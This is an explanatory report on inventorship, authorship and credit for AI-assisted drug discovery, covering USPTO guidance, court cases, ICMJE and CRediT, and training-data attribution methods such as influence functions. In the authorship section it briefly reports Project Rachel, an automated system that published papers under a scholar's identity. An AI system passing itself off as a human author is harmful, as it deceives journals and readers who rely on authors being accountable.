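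The USPTO's guidance has no rule for people who build or train models, but they may still be inventors of the output. Developers and fine-tuners are human, and the USPTO tells examiners to apply the Pannu factors when several humans help to create an invention with AI. The USPTO could withdraw its own rule about builders, but it could not withdraw *Dana-Farber*, and it cannot bind the courts, which decide who the inventors are if anyone challenges a patent. As Bloomberg Government's *How Do You Characterize AI's Contributions in Drug Discovery?* points out, the guidance is straightforward for a single inventor with a tool but does not account for differences between models.

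Developers might also rely on the Federal Circuit's *Falana v. Kent State University* (2012). The court held that a scientist who had developed a method of making a group of compounds was a joint inventor of the compounds. According to Finnegan, the holding applies when the method takes more than ordinary skill. But a way of making a compound is part of its conception, whereas a developer supplies only a way of finding structures. If the model also proposes a new way of making the compound, the developer's claim is hardly stronger, because no one on its staff knew the method either.

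### Unwanted co-inventors

In IPWatchdog's *The Real Danger of AI Developers Becoming Unwanted Co-Inventors* (2025), Stewart Myers warns companies that the makers of specialised models could acquire shares in those companies' patents. Myers compares the developer of a general model to someone who writes a reference work, who has not conceived any of its readers' particular inventions. The makers of a model built to design a molecule that blocks a certain enzyme, by contrast, may have built part of the solution into it. If that part is significant, they are joint inventors and initially co-own the patent.

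In Myers's example, a team at a technology company trains a model to design battery materials with a higher energy density. A university scientist who has never met the team uses the model, finds a new compound and patents it. If the team members are joint inventors, they could license the compound to the university's competitors, as Choi did with Yoon's surgical instrument. Myers relied heavily on the USPTO's rule about builders, which the agency has since withdrawn, but someone could make much the same argument from *Dana-Farber*.

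Several readers objected that the developers had not conceived the invention. One compared them to a professor who teaches a student how to study molecules. If the student later invents something without the professor's help, the professor is not an inventor. Another argued that developers cannot foresee what users will ask for, and that a system whose developers had already thought of all its answers would be a look-up table.

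This seems right for general models, but it doesn't settle the question for every specialised one. A joint inventor need not have had the whole idea, so not knowing the compound's structure does not by itself rule a developer out. But the developer must point to some part of the claimed invention that a person on its staff had in mind. In the USPTO's second drug scenario, the best candidates are the five properties that Marisa chose, and even those look more like a goal than a solution. The design of Raghu's neural network seems even less likely to count as part of the molecule.

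The second reader also thought that Myers's argument would backfire. If building the model amounted to making the inventions, the inventions would date from the model's release, and anyone who applied for a patent more than a year later might be too late. This would be a serious problem for a developer who claimed to have conceived the entire compound, but it is a weaker objection to a claim of having supplied one part, because earlier publication did not rule out Freeman and Wood as joint inventors in *Dana-Farber*.

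The lack of any joint work is a better objection. Bio.News' *Who invented what?* reports a panel discussion of two imaginary scientists who talk about a beetle toxin at a conference, develop it separately and collaborate only afterwards. The panel stressed that joint inventorship requires collaboration before conception. Downloading a model, or paying to use one, involves even less collaboration than a conversation at a conference. The objection would defeat the battery team's claim, because the team had no contact with the scientist, but not the claim of a fine-tuner who built a model at a customer's request, discussed the target with the customer's chemists and adjusted the model after seeing their results.

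People who work together like this normally have a contract, which can settle who will own any inventions. The USPTO noted in 2024 that inventors may assign their rights to the developer of the AI system, and a developer's staff can also assign theirs to the customer. IPKat points out that drug companies have negotiated over similar platform technologies for decades. But a contract cannot change who the inventors are. If a fine-tuner's employee helped to conceive the compound, the patent must name that employee, even if the customer owns all the rights. A contract also binds only those who agree to it, which is a problem when A releases a model, B modifies it and D sells access to someone A has never heard of.

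Myers's warning therefore matters most for made-to-order models, where the fine-tuner and the user exchange ideas but forget to agree on ownership. It is mostly theoretical for the big developers of general models.

### The compound example

| Party | Likely result | What could change it |
|---|---|---|
| A's staff, who trained the base model | Not inventors: they had no particular compound or target in mind | Joining B and E in work on this target |
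| B's staff, who fine-tuned it for chemistry | Probably not inventors | Building the model for this target with E, and supplying part of the idea of the compound |
| C's staff, who supplied the assay data | Not inventors | Discovering how to attack the target, and working with B or E to use the discovery |
| D's staff, who sold access | Not inventors | Helping E to redesign the compound |
| E, who prompted the model | Uncertain | Setting detailed requirements, changing the structure or devising a way to make it |

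B's position depends the most on the details. B's staff fine-tuned a model for chemistry in general, so their case is close to that of Lauren, who was not an inventor under the 2024 guidance. If they had built it for E's target, their case would have been closer to that of Raghu, who was an inventor under the same guidance. Today they would need to meet the ordinary test for joint inventors, which even Raghu might fail.

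C's data may have mattered more to the compound than anything B did. But even if C's scientists had made an important discovery about the target, they would have to link it to E's invention. *AI Is Inventing Molecules*, by the patent lawyers Goldstein and Holman (2026), describes a case in which Vanderbilt University tried to have its scientists named as inventors of the drug tadalafil. They had done related research, but the Federal Circuit rejected the claim because the evidence did not show that the named inventors had relied on that research in conceiving the compound. C would face the same difficulty and another, because its data reached E only through the weights of a model. Proof that the data influenced the output would not show that anyone at C had collaborated with E. Ordinary data providers therefore get nothing under patent law, and any payment would have to come from a contract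 or a separate scheme.

### When no human conceived the compound

E's own position is hardest to assess if E did very little. Suppose E names a target and asks the model for a compound that acts on it. The model returns one structure and a standard method for making it. E has the compound made, and it works. Nobody had this structure in mind before the model generated it.

Real projects already come close to this. Goldstein and Holman describe a 2025 study in which AI models generated nearly 30 million candidate antibiotics. After filtering, the researchers selected 22 to synthesize and test, and one of them, DN1, was potent against *Staphylococcus aureus*. The researchers defined the problem and the criteria for success but did not know DN1's structure until the system produced it. Goldstein and Holman say they don't have enough facts to judge who invented it.

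E could argue that conception happened when E read and understood the output. Courts require an inventor to recognise and appreciate the invention, so an unnoticed accident does not count. After reading the structure and the method, E also knows every element of the claim and can describe it precisely, which the USPTO now appears to ask for. Goldstein and Holman mention a 2016 decision that helps E, *Bergendahl v. Sasai*, in which the patent appeal board held that the researcher who identified the active structure among several was its inventor, because nobody had conceived it before. E's case would be stronger still if making and testing the compound took real experimental work, because in unpredictable fields such as chemistry, courts sometimes accept that conception is not complete until an experiment succeeds.

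But this argument would fail if the compound had come from a person. If the human chemist F had sent E the same structure, E could not have become its inventor by reading the letter and seeing that the idea was good. In its 2025 guidance, the USPTO cites an 1853 Supreme Court decision that Samuel Morse was no less an inventor for having got information from books and experts. Morse, however, combined that information into an invention of his own, whereas E receives the whole compound. As the law stands, E's claim is probably weak if E copied the structure straight from the output, and much stronger if E chose among candidates by experiment or changed the molecule.

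If neither E nor anyone else is an inventor, there is no valid patent. Under the 2024 guidance, an examiner who knew the facts would have rejected the claim. Now the question is more likely to come up years later, when a competitor has a reason to raise it. Sterne Kessler's *When AI drives discovery* (2026) describes a hypothetical case in which a generic drug manufacturer attacks a company's main patent on an approved peptide drug about a year before the company's other protection runs out. The manufacturer argues that no human invented the compound and that the company misled the USPTO by naming its founders as inventors.

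Goldstein and Holman, who work at the same law firm, think many patents could fail this way even when people did contribute. They argue that if an AI system supplied a significant part of the idea, the human's conception was incomplete, so the list of inventors is wrong and nobody can correct it, because the law does not allow an AI system on the list. They compare this to *Fortress Iron*, in which patents were invalid because their owner could not find Huang, a human inventor the patents had not named. The comparison is inexact because the law required the patents to name Huang, whereas under *Thaler* an AI system is not an inventor, so leaving it off the list does not omit one. Patents on AI-assisted inventions would be at risk only if a court also held that what a person learns from an AI tool cannot complete that person's conception. The USPTO's view of AI as a tool implies that it can.

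US courts may not have settled this yet. 商傳媒's *AI時代發明權歸屬陷挑戰 美專利局新指導法院不買單* (2026), a Taiwanese news report from November, summarises a warning from the law firm Nixon Peabody that judges had not yet given their view of the USPTO's approach. The firm also warned that, after *Fortress Iron*, a single claim without a human inventor might invalidate a whole patent, even if people invented the other claims. It advised companies to keep specific prompts as evidence. Giving a system the genetic data of particular cancer patients and asking for genes that meet set conditions is better evidence than asking for every possible treatment. If the prompt was vague, the company would have to show that someone did creative selection or testing afterwards.

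Thaler has also failed to secure copyright in the United States for a work made by AI, and the Supreme Court has refused to hear his case (Holland & Knight, 2026). Most other countries have also refused to accept DABUS as an inventor. *India's Patent Office Rejects AI as Inventor in Landmark DABUS Decision* (European Commission IP Helpdesk, July 2026) reports that India has done the same.

Courts that rejected DABUS as an inventor have differed in how they treated the people behind it. In December 2023, the UK Supreme Court held unanimously that an inventor must be a natural person and that owning DABUS did not entitle Thaler to patents on its output. Insurance Journal (2023) reports that the judges did not decide whether advances a machine makes on its own should be patentable.

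The German Federal Court of Justice also required a human inventor in June 2024, but it made naming one much easier. According to Brooks Kushman, the court held that it is possible and necessary to name a person even when an AI system has contributed substantially. It let Thaler's application proceed with him named as the inventor and a statement that he had prompted DABUS to generate the invention. A Swiss court took a similar approach in 2025. On the procedural question before it, the court accepted Thaler's statement that he had provided data, trained DABUS, received its output and recognised that the result was patentable as sufficient.

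These decisions reduce the risk that an invention has no inventor, but they give little guidance on how to divide credit among several people. Thaler was the developer, data provider and user of DABUS, so the German and Swiss courts did not have to decide which of these roles made him an inventor. In the compound example, A, B, C and E hold those roles separately.

Goldstein and Holman want Congress to stop requiring patents to name inventors. They would replace "individual" in the Patent Act's definition of an inventor with "inventive entity", abolish the inventor's oath, and let whoever owns an invention apply for the patent. That would protect drugs like DN1 from challenges over who conceived them and give companies less reason to keep such discoveries secret. But the proposed wording does not define who owns an invention that a model produced. A, B, D and E might each claim ownership,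 and they could no longer settle the matter by asking who had the idea.

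## How science assigns authorship and contributor roles

A scientific paper on the compound would need a list of names, just as the patent does, but the two lists might differ. Journals use an authorship rule to decide whose names go on the paper and a standard set of contributor roles to describe what those people did. Both developed around teams of people who know one another, so they are awkward to apply to a trained model.

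### Who counts as an author

The best-known rule comes from the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE). Under ICMJE's *Defining the Role of Authors and Contributors*, an author must:

1. contribute substantially to the conception or design of the work, or to acquiring, analysing or interpreting its data;
2. draft the paper or critically review its intellectual content;
3. approve the final version;
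4. agree to be accountable for all of the work, by making sure that someone investigates and resolves any question about its accuracy or integrity.

Anyone who meets all four criteria should be an author, and anyone who misses one belongs in the acknowledgments. Raising money, general supervision of the group or editing the prose is not enough on its own. ICMJE also says that anyone who contributed enough to the research must get the chance to work on the draft and approve it, so that a senior researcher can't keep a colleague off the paper by withholding the draft.

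The rule is easier to satisfy than the test for joint inventors in that collecting or analysing data counts. A pathologist who examines tumour samples, as David Dorfman did for Gordon Freeman, could therefore be an author of the resulting paper without being an inventor. It is stricter in another way, because someone who contributes the crucial idea, such as a compound, is not an author if they refuse to answer for the paper.

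Authorship therefore joins credit and accountability, which patent law keeps apart, because nobody can take credit for a paper without agreeing to answer for it. That duty covers only the paper's accuracy and honesty, and authors owe it to readers, journals and their own institutions. Each author should also be able to say which co-author is responsible for each of the other parts of the work. The authors apply the criteria themselves, and if they cannot agree, ICMJE wants their institution, not the journal's editor, to investigate.

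People who supply material for a study are a borderline case. Under the US National Institutes of Health's table for its own scientists, revised in March (NIH, 2026), supplying novel animals or reagents earns authorship, but supplying previously published ones does not. Supplying patients may earn it, depending on the circumstances, while supplying money or space earns only an acknowledgment. ICMJE tells editors to question a paper that uses data from a low- or middle-income country but has no local authors, and says the omission may lead to rejection. Neither body addresses data that reached the authors through a model.

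### Who did what

A list of authors doesn't show what any of them contributed. The Contributor Roles Taxonomy, or CRediT, fills that gap with 14 roles:

| Role | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Conceptualization | Ideas and research goals |
| Methodology | Designing methods; creating models |
| Software | Writing and testing code |
| Validation | Checking that results can be reproduced |
| Formal analysis | Statistical, mathematical or computational analysis |
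| Investigation | Doing experiments or collecting evidence |
| Resources | Supplying materials, patients, samples, instruments, computing or analysis tools |
| Data curation | Annotating, cleaning and maintaining data |
| Writing – original draft | Writing the first draft |
| Writing – review & editing | Commenting on the draft and revising it |
| Visualization | Making figures and presenting data |
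| Supervision | Overseeing the research and mentoring |
| Project administration | Managing and coordinating the work |
| Funding acquisition | Obtaining the money |

One person can have several roles, and a project need not use all of them. Teams can also add a degree to each role, which Allen Neural Dynamics lists as lead, equal or supporting. Suppose that E writes a paper on the compound with two colleagues, G, who synthesised it, and H, who tested it on cells. Their statement might read:

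> E: Conceptualization (lead), Formal analysis (lead), Writing – original draft (lead); G: Investigation (equal), Methodology (lead), Writing – review & editing (equal); H: Investigation (equal), Validation (lead), Writing – review & editing (equal).

A reader can now see that E wrote the draft and that G and H did the laboratory work. The statement doesn't show whether the idea mattered more than the synthesis. It also doesn't show why these three people are authors, because CRediT sets no threshold for authorship. A technician who only ran the instruments could have the Investigation role and still belong in the acknowledgments.

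E's "Formal analysis" covers the work with the AI model. *Enhancing, Understanding and Adoption of the Contributor Roles Taxonomy (CRediT)* (Hosseini, Kerridge and colleagues, 2026) includes the sample tasks that CRediT's committee has published for each role. Applying AI models to predict outcomes is listed under Formal analysis, so the role goes to the person who used the model. The role definitions could also cover the other parties. Firm A and firm D arguably supplied an analysis tool, which falls under Resources, and someone at hospital C presumably curated the assay data. They are missing from the statement because they are not on the team.

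### How well CRediT works

CRediT came into general use in 2015 and became a formal US standard in 2022. Hosseini and colleagues report that it appeared in 22.5 percent of the research articles, preprints and conference papers from 2024 whose full text the Dimensions database could search. *OpenAlex now shows who did what on a paper* (Jason, 2026) gives a lower figure, 11.8 percent, for the 2024 articles whose full text is in OpenAlex, a free index of research. OpenAlex records roles from a paper's text only when the contribution statement uses CRediT's own terms and every role matches a named author, which probably explains part of the difference.

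Until recently, most of this information stayed inside the papers. Many journals collect roles only as a sentence at the end of the manuscript, so databases cannot read them reliably. Crossref, which registers metadata for scholarly publications, could record only one role per contributor until July 2026, when it added support for CRediT and multiple roles per person, according to its *Schema 5.5 now available*. OpenAlex now has roles for about 3 million works, of which 93 percent list someone as writing the original draft and 40 percent list someone in the Software role.

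To check its extraction of contributor roles, OpenAlex had two AI models read the contribution statements of 300 works, and 99.9 percent of the roles it had recorded matched their reading. This is good evidence that OpenAlex copies the statements correctly, but it doesn't show that the statements are true, because authors report their own roles and journals have little means of checking them.

The statements also tend to leave out people who are not authors. Pedersen and Holcombe (2026), in *Science runs on invisible labour—and thank-yous aren’t enough*, describe a university employee with a PhD who maintains brain-imaging equipment and advises researchers on their experiments. If this person appears in a paper at all, it is probably in the acknowledgments, and the databases that managers and funders consult do not cover those. CRediT allows for contributors who are not authors, and a free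 web tool called tenzing can record their roles. But Kovacs, in *Managing and submitting article information using CRediT and tenzing*, points out that such people are still largely absent from article metadata. If journals often fail to record people who work directly with the authors, they are unlikely to record a model's data providers.

The most demanding use of CRediT is in disputes. *Using the contributor role taxonomy (CRediT) as a tool* (Partin and Hosseini, 2025) describes how NIH handles the dozen or so authorship conflicts that arise each year among its own researchers. If informal talks fail, an investigator gives each side a spreadsheet of the 14 roles to fill in with what everyone did. In a second spreadsheet, which lists every figure in the paper, each side records who acquired, analysed and interpreted the data. The investigator may also ask for dates, because a dispute can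 arise when someone leaves and others do much of the remaining work. A senior official then makes a binding decision, and NIH can ask a journal to correct or retract the paper if the authors ignore that decision.

NIH resolves about three-quarters of all reported conflicts within a few months. Partin and Hosseini say CRediT helps by giving the two sides a common vocabulary. This seems plausible, but they have no comparison with disputes handled without it, and they suggest that future research test the effect. They also acknowledge that having more roles does not mean having contributed more, and that CRediT does not rank the roles. Some disputants would like a numerical score, but Partin and Hosseini think this is unfeasible because contributions depend so much on context. The official still has to judge whether designing an experiment outweighs carrying it out.

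CRediT's 14 roles have not changed since 2015. Researchers have proposed many new ones, and Hosseini and colleagues accept that the list needs updating, partly because of AI. But they say that the proposals diverge, that too many additions would make the list harder to use across disciplines, and that a revision would take coordination and money that are currently unavailable.

### Why journals bar AI systems as authors

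ICMJE rules out chatbots as authors because a chatbot cannot take responsibility for whether a paper is accurate, honest and original. ICMJE (2026) expanded its guidance on AI in January, and its *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Publishing* also tells authors not to cite an AI system as an author. Publishers and scientific societies have mostly reached the same position.

The courts that refused to accept DABUS as an inventor relied on the meaning of words such as "individual", whereas journals exclude AI models as authors because the models cannot be held accountable. A model that designed the study, analysed the data and wrote the whole paper would still not be an author. Pennock (2026), in *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents*, defends this result even for systems that can carry out research independently, because nobody can hold them morally responsible.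 The scientists who use them must oversee them, disclose what they did, and answer questions from other scientists and the public.

The argument is convincing on accountability but has much less bearing on credit. A model's inability to answer for a paper is a reason not to call it an author, but it doesn't show that the people who ran the model did the model's work. In *Rethinking Publication*, Lu, Karanjai and colleagues (2026) make a related complaint, that a person can end up accountable for output they neither directed nor checked. ICMJE's criteria ought to prevent this, since such a person has hardly made a substantial contribution. If nobody involved has made one, the paper has no eligible author, just as a compound that nobody conceived has no inventor.

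Journals cannot easily enforce the ban on AI authorship. *AICID* (Vidal and Monperrus, 2026) describes Project Rachel, in which an automated system with a scholar's identity published more than a dozen papers, gathered citations and received an invitation to review for a journal. Disclosure rules have also had little visible effect. Lu and colleagues cite a study in which about 0.1 percent of more than 75,000 papers published since 2023 explicitly disclosed AI use, although 70 percent of journals had adopted policies on it. Some of the other authors presumably had nothing to disclose, but surely not all of them. Lu and colleagues attribute the low rate to incentives, because an author who discloses AI use risks stigma and gains nothing.

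### Recording the AI's part

ICMJE asks authors to name the AI tool they used and say what they used it for. It asks them to describe help with writing in the acknowledgments, and help with data collection, analysis or figures in the methods section. Xexéo (2026) objects in *A Faceted Proposal for Transparent Attribution of AI-Assisted Text Production* that a sentence such as "AI was used in the preparation of this manuscript" can be true but almost uninformative. Xexéo would label individual sections or paragraphs by what the AI did to them, how it generated the text and how a person evaluated it. Optional labels would cover the author's intent, the author's control over the process and whether records survive.

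In *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm*, Mo (2026) proposes disclosure rules that cover the research as well as the writing. Papers would declare which kinds of work involved AI, such as suggesting hypotheses, designing experiments or generating code, and would name the person responsible for verifying each contribution. They would also give the model's exact version, the date and point of access, the hidden instructions and the sampling settings. Naming a verifier would fill a gap in the ICMJE system, which expects each author to know which co-author is responsible for each part of a paper. No co-author is responsible for the part a model produced unless someone accepts that responsibility.

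Vidal and Monperrus propose giving each AI system an AI Contributor Identifier (AICID), modelled on the ORCID numbers that identify human researchers. Each record would contain the system's name, its base model and version, its publications, and the ORCID of at least one human operator. If a paper turned out to contain fabricated data, anyone could look up who had been running the system. The scheme's weak point is that an operator who switches to a new model may keep the old identifier or request a new one, so two papers with the same AICID could come from quite different systems.

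Others work backwards from the result. In *From Formulation to Articulation*, a study of AI-assisted work in information theory (the mathematics of communication and data compression), Tian and Narayanan (2026) suggest attributing each substantive component of a paper separately, whether it is a lemma (an intermediate result in a proof), a reduction of one problem to another, a counterexample or a computer-checked certificate. A short lemma may deserve prominent mention if it removed the main obstacle. They also classify AI's involvement at each stage, from posing the problem to explaining the answer. At the first stage, they distinguish problems that people specified, that AI refined and that AI originated.

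Tian and Narayanan's scheme treats origin and verification separately. If a model supplies a lemma and the authors check it, the authors can vouch for it, but it remains an AI-assisted contribution. This usefully separates credit from accountability within a single proof. Tian and Narayanan reject percentage splits between people and machines because measuring by time, length, originality or importance would give different numbers, and because contributions depend on one another. They also concede that some long collaborations are too intertwined to divide into components.

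These schemes record a good deal about the model's use but very little about its makers:

| Scheme | The AI's part | The model | The people |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICMJE | Purpose of use | Name of the tool | Authors, who are responsible for everything |
| Xexéo | What the AI did to each passage | The system, as a tool | Authors, and how they reviewed the text |
| Mo | Category of contribution | Exact version and settings | Whoever verified each contribution |
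| Vidal and Monperrus | Linked publications | Base model and version | The operator |
| Tian and Narayanan | Components, and involvement at each stage | How the researchers used it | Researchers, and earlier work where it explains the process |

The developer appears only through the name of its product. A fine-tuner can easily be left out, since an AICID for a system built on B's fine-tuned version of A's model might record A's base model and the operator but not B. None of the schemes has a field for data providers. Tian and Narayanan say they leave out most earlier contributions because they want to describe the research process, not allocate credit.

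In principle, a reader could trace the exact version of a model to its model card, which describes how the model works and what it is for, and from there to datasheets describing the datasets. That chain would reach C only if B had published the hospital's name. In October, NISO (2026) announced a 12-month pilot to develop metadata for tracing scholarly content that AI systems retrieve. This metadata could be used to credit a paper that D's product looks up while answering E, but not one that shaped the model's weights during training. According to *A Look at the “Story of Crossref’s Metadata Development”* (Price, 2026), Crossref also plans to add identifiers for organisations, which would at least give a hospital or a firm a place in the record.

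### Less credit, but as much blame?

*Generative AI entails a credit–blame asymmetry* (Porsdam Mann, Earp and colleagues, 2023) argues that when a model does more of the work, its user's credit for a good result falls further than their blame for a bad one. People usually earn credit through effort and skill, and a model can replace much of both. Blame doesn't require effort or skill. Someone who publishes a false claim without checking it has been careless, whether they or a model came up with it.

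In *Credit and blame for AI-generated content*, members of the same group (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) later asked about 1,800 people in the United States, the United Kingdom, China and Singapore to judge people who had produced something good or harmful with or without AI. Participants generally gave more credit to users whose model had learned from their own earlier writing than to users of a standard model. The type of model made no significant difference to blame, with a partial exception in China. People therefore seem willing to give users some credit for supplying the training data, but these results don't show how much credit they would give a stranger who supplied it.

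One reply is that researchers' work has shifted to other tasks, and credit should shift with it. Tian and Narayanan expect researchers to get less credit for discovery itself and more for formulating problems, checking results and explaining them. On this view, E might deserve little credit for the compound's structure but a good deal for choosing a worthwhile target and showing that the compound works.

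Lu and colleagues would put this into practice by having reviewers grade the human contribution against what the best automated systems could do at the time. Grade A work is within reach of such a system, grade B needs human direction at identifiable stages, and grade C needs someone to formulate a question no system would have reached. Reviewers would judge the soundness of the findings separately, so a fully automated paper could still be published as good science. The grades resemble the Pannu factor that gives no credit for explaining what people in the field already know. The grades would be hard to apply because reviewers would need up-to-date knowledge of what AI can do, and a paper that earned a C one year might earn an A the next.

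The argument about blame is also weaker than it looks. If E checked the compound as carefully as any chemist would and still missed the danger, E was not careless and may not be to blame. ICMJE would still require E to help find out what went wrong, since accountability doesn't depend on fault. The asymmetry between credit and blame is therefore strongest for people who don't check. It also leaves some credit unassigned, because a user deserving less doesn't mean that the developer, the fine-tuner or the data providers deserve more.

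### AlphaFold and the Protein Data Bank

In one famous case, the developers did get the credit. Demis Hassabis and John Jumper shared half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind model that predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. David Baker received the other half for designing new proteins by computer. Determining a single structure experimentally could take years, and AlphaFold learned from the structures that scientists had been depositing for about fifty years in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank.

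The depositors received credit mainly through citation. Many had already authored papers on their structures, and the 2021 AlphaFold paper cited the archive. But citing an archive credits the people who run it more visibly than the thousands who contributed structures to it. AlphaFold would have been practically the same without any one structure, but if nobody had deposited any, it would have had no experimental structures to learn from.

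The prize also left out most of the developers, because no more than three people can share a Nobel Prize and the 2021 paper had more than thirty authors. The others contributed to the work too, but the prize doesn't record what they did.

There are good reasons to treat the developers and depositors differently. The depositors did not set out to build AlphaFold, took no part in designing it and could not have answered for the 2021 paper, so ICMJE's criteria would exclude them as authors. Citation suits them because it credits people without requiring them to approve or defend what others later do with their work. It works less well when credit must be proportional to contribution, since a citation looks the same whether the cited work was indispensable or mentioned only as a courtesy.

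Scientists who use AlphaFold can cite its developers, but they are responsible for their own conclusions. Mo cites a 2025 analysis of 74 structures of one family of cell receptors, in which the newer AlphaFold3 predicted the receptors' overall shape accurately but often misplaced the molecules that bind to them. Someone who publishes a drug target based on such a prediction remains responsible for the paper, even though most of the credit for the method belongs to others.

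### The compound example

E, G and H clearly qualify as authors of the paper on the compound if they all helped with the draft and agree to answer for it. E has a stronger claim to authorship than to inventorship under patent law. A chemist who copies a structure from the model's output may not have conceived it, but designing the study and interpreting the tests are enough for authorship. The paper could therefore have three undisputed authors while the patent has no valid inventor.

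A's staff are not authors, because they did nothing for this study. If D says which model its product uses, E should name A's model in the methods section and can cite the paper that introduced it. D's staff are in much the same position. They might merit an acknowledgment for unusual help, but selling access is closer to providing space or equipment than to doing research.

B's staff could qualify as authors more easily than as inventors. If they had fine-tuned the model for E's target, analysed its predictions with E and worked on the draft, they would meet ICMJE's criteria even if they had not conceived any part of the molecule. Their CRediT roles would probably be Methodology, Software and Formal analysis. In the example, however, they built a general chemistry model and never heard of E's project, so they can expect at most a citation.

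C's staff acquired the data, which sounds like ICMJE's first criterion. But they did so for the hospital's own purposes, and they didn't see the draft or agree to be accountable for it. Their best chance of credit is to publish the assay data as a dataset in their own names. In September, Dryad (2026), a repository for research data, began listing nine of the CRediT roles for the people who create its datasets. B could then cite the dataset when it released the model, and E could cite it in the paper. Unless B discloses its sources, E has no way of knowing that the hospital was involved.

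Suppose the paper called the compound promising and safe in cells, and patients who took it were later injured. Readers could ask E, G and H to explain their tests, and the journal could correct or retract the paper if the results were wrong. But B's staff are not authors, so ICMJE's criteria would not require them to tell the journal even if they knew that C's data contained no toxicity results. A retraction would also not compensate the patients.

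## Tracing an output back to training data

Computer scientists use training data attribution to estimate how a model's output would have differed if particular examples, such as a hospital's records, had been missing from the training data. Neither inventorship nor authorship depends on the size of that difference.

The goal is to find an example's leave-one-out effect. A researcher can measure it directly by training the model with and without the example and comparing, for instance, the probability that it gives a certain answer. This is simple but takes a great deal of computation. *LoRIF* (2026) trained 2,550 small language models to measure the effects of just 50 passages in a training set of 1,024, because it repeated the process with 50 random seeds (the numbers that fix the chance elements of training). Nobody could do this for a large commercial model, so most methods estimate the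 effect without retraining.

### The influence function

The best-known estimate is the influence function, which comes from classical statistics. The researcher works out what would happen if a training example counted for slightly less, then extrapolates to estimate the effect of removing it entirely.

Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, give the derivation. Training adjusts the model's parameters (another name for its weights), written θ, to make the average loss as small as possible. The loss ℓ measures the model's error on one example, so with N examples the average is:

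L(θ) = (ℓ₁(θ) + ℓ₂(θ) + … + ℓ_N(θ)) / N

To make example k count for less, subtract a small multiple ε of its loss, which gives L(θ) − εℓ_k(θ). When ε is 0 the example counts in full, and when ε is 1/N it has gone. At the lowest point of this new loss the slope is zero:

∇L(θ) − ε∇ℓ_k(θ) = 0

As ε grows, the lowest point moves, but the slope there must stay at zero. Differentiating the equation with respect to ε, at ε = 0, therefore shows how fast the parameters move:

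dθ/dε = H⁻¹∇ℓ_k(θ)

Full removal means setting ε to 1/N. Multiplying by ∇m then converts the movement of the parameters into a change in m, the quantity of interest:

change in m after removing k ≈ (1/N) × ∇mᵀH⁻¹∇ℓ_k

Here ᵀ marks a dot product, which multiplies two lists of numbers entry by entry and adds up the results. A minimal example is a model with one parameter that predicts the mean of 4, 6, 8 and 22, which is 10. The formula applies because the mean minimises the squared error.

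| Symbol | Meaning | Value when removing 22 |
|---|---|---|
| N | Number of training examples | 4 |
| θ | The model's parameters | 10 |
| ℓ_k | Loss on example k | ½(θ − 22)² |
| ∇ℓ_k | Gradient: how fast that loss rises as each parameter increases | 10 − 22 = −12 |
| H | Hessian: how fast the gradient of the average loss changes, or its curvature | 1 |
| H⁻¹ | Inverse of the Hessian: how far the parameters give way to a push | 1 |
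| m | The quantity measured | The prediction, 10 |
| ∇m | How fast m rises as each parameter increases | 1 |

The estimated change is −12/4, or −3, so removing 22 should lower the prediction from 10 to 7. The prediction actually falls by 4, to 6, which is the mean of 4, 6 and 8.

The estimate is too small because it assumes the prediction keeps falling at its initial rate. As 22 loses weight, the prediction moves away from it, and the gap widens from 12 to 16. The curvature also drops from 1 to ¾, because less data remains to hold the prediction in place. Together, these changes raise the rate from 12 to about 21 by the time 22 is fully removed. If an example lies 12 from the mean of N examples, the true effect of removing it from this model is 12/(N − 1) and the estimate is 12/N, so with a million examples the difference would be negligible.

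The error returns when someone removes a large group. Removing both 8 and 22 lowers the mean by 5, to 5, but the two separate estimates add up to a fall of only 2.5, and even the exact leave-one-out effects add up to only 3.3. A hospital that supplied thousands of records therefore can't assume that the effects of single records add up to the effect of the whole collection.

The derivation also assumes that the loss has one lowest point and that training finds it, which is unrealistic for a large neural network. Mlodozeniec and colleagues partly defend influence functions by proving that, under certain conditions, they approximate the result of following the training process itself for long enough, even when the loss has many low points.

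### Reaching large models

The Hessian of a model with a billion parameters has a billion billion entries, so it is far too large to store or invert. Methods such as K-FAC and EK-FAC treat each layer separately and approximate its curvature with two much smaller matrices. Other methods drop the Hessian and compare gradients directly. If a training example and the output would push the parameters in similar directions, training on the example probably made the output more likely.

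The gradients are huge too, since each has one entry for every parameter. TRAK and similar methods multiply them by a random matrix, which shrinks them while roughly preserving how similar they are. *dattri-LLM* (Liu, Zhou et al., 2026), a software library for attribution, used this kind of compression to run three methods on a model with 110 billion parameters, using four H200 chips. With EK-FAC, it processed 5.6 passages a second, each 512 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one). At that speed, a training set of 4.6 trillion tokens would take about 50 years on the four chips, or a few weeks on several thousand, which a large developer could afford but a hospital could not.

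Trajectory methods follow an example's effect through the training run. Each training step uses a small batch of examples to adjust the model's parameters. If an example had been missing from its batch, the parameters would have been slightly different, and every later step would have enlarged or reduced the difference. Unrolled differentiation calculates how much of that difference remains at the end of training. Mlodozeniec and colleagues note that this tends to work better than influence functions but takes more computation. TracIn takes less computation and adds up the similarity between gradients at several saved points in the run.

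Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, start from the output instead. They make two altered copies of a finished model, training one for ten steps towards a piece of the model's own output and the other for ten steps away from it. They then measure the loss of each training example under both copies and give the highest scores to the examples whose loss differs most. Their hypothesis is that if learning the output changes the model's performance on an example, learning the example probably affected the output. This method avoids calculating a separate gradient for every training example each time someone asks about an output.

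They tested the method on small GPT-2-style models trained from scratch on Wikipedia abstracts or on books from Project Gutenberg. For four outputs of the Gutenberg model, they deleted the 20, 50 or 100 highest-scoring passages and retrained. This raised the loss on those outputs more than deleting the passages picked by three rival methods did. The result is good evidence for the method, though from a very small test. The method is also awkward for anyone claiming credit, because it ignores the direction of the change in loss, so a passage that made the output less likely can score as highly as one that made it more likely.

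### Matching text to text

A much faster approach is to search the training data for the output's wording. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that does this for the OLMo models of the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). The tool depends on access to the models' full training data, which Ai2, unusually, has published. For the largest model, that data was 3.2 billion documents containing 4.6 trillion tokens.

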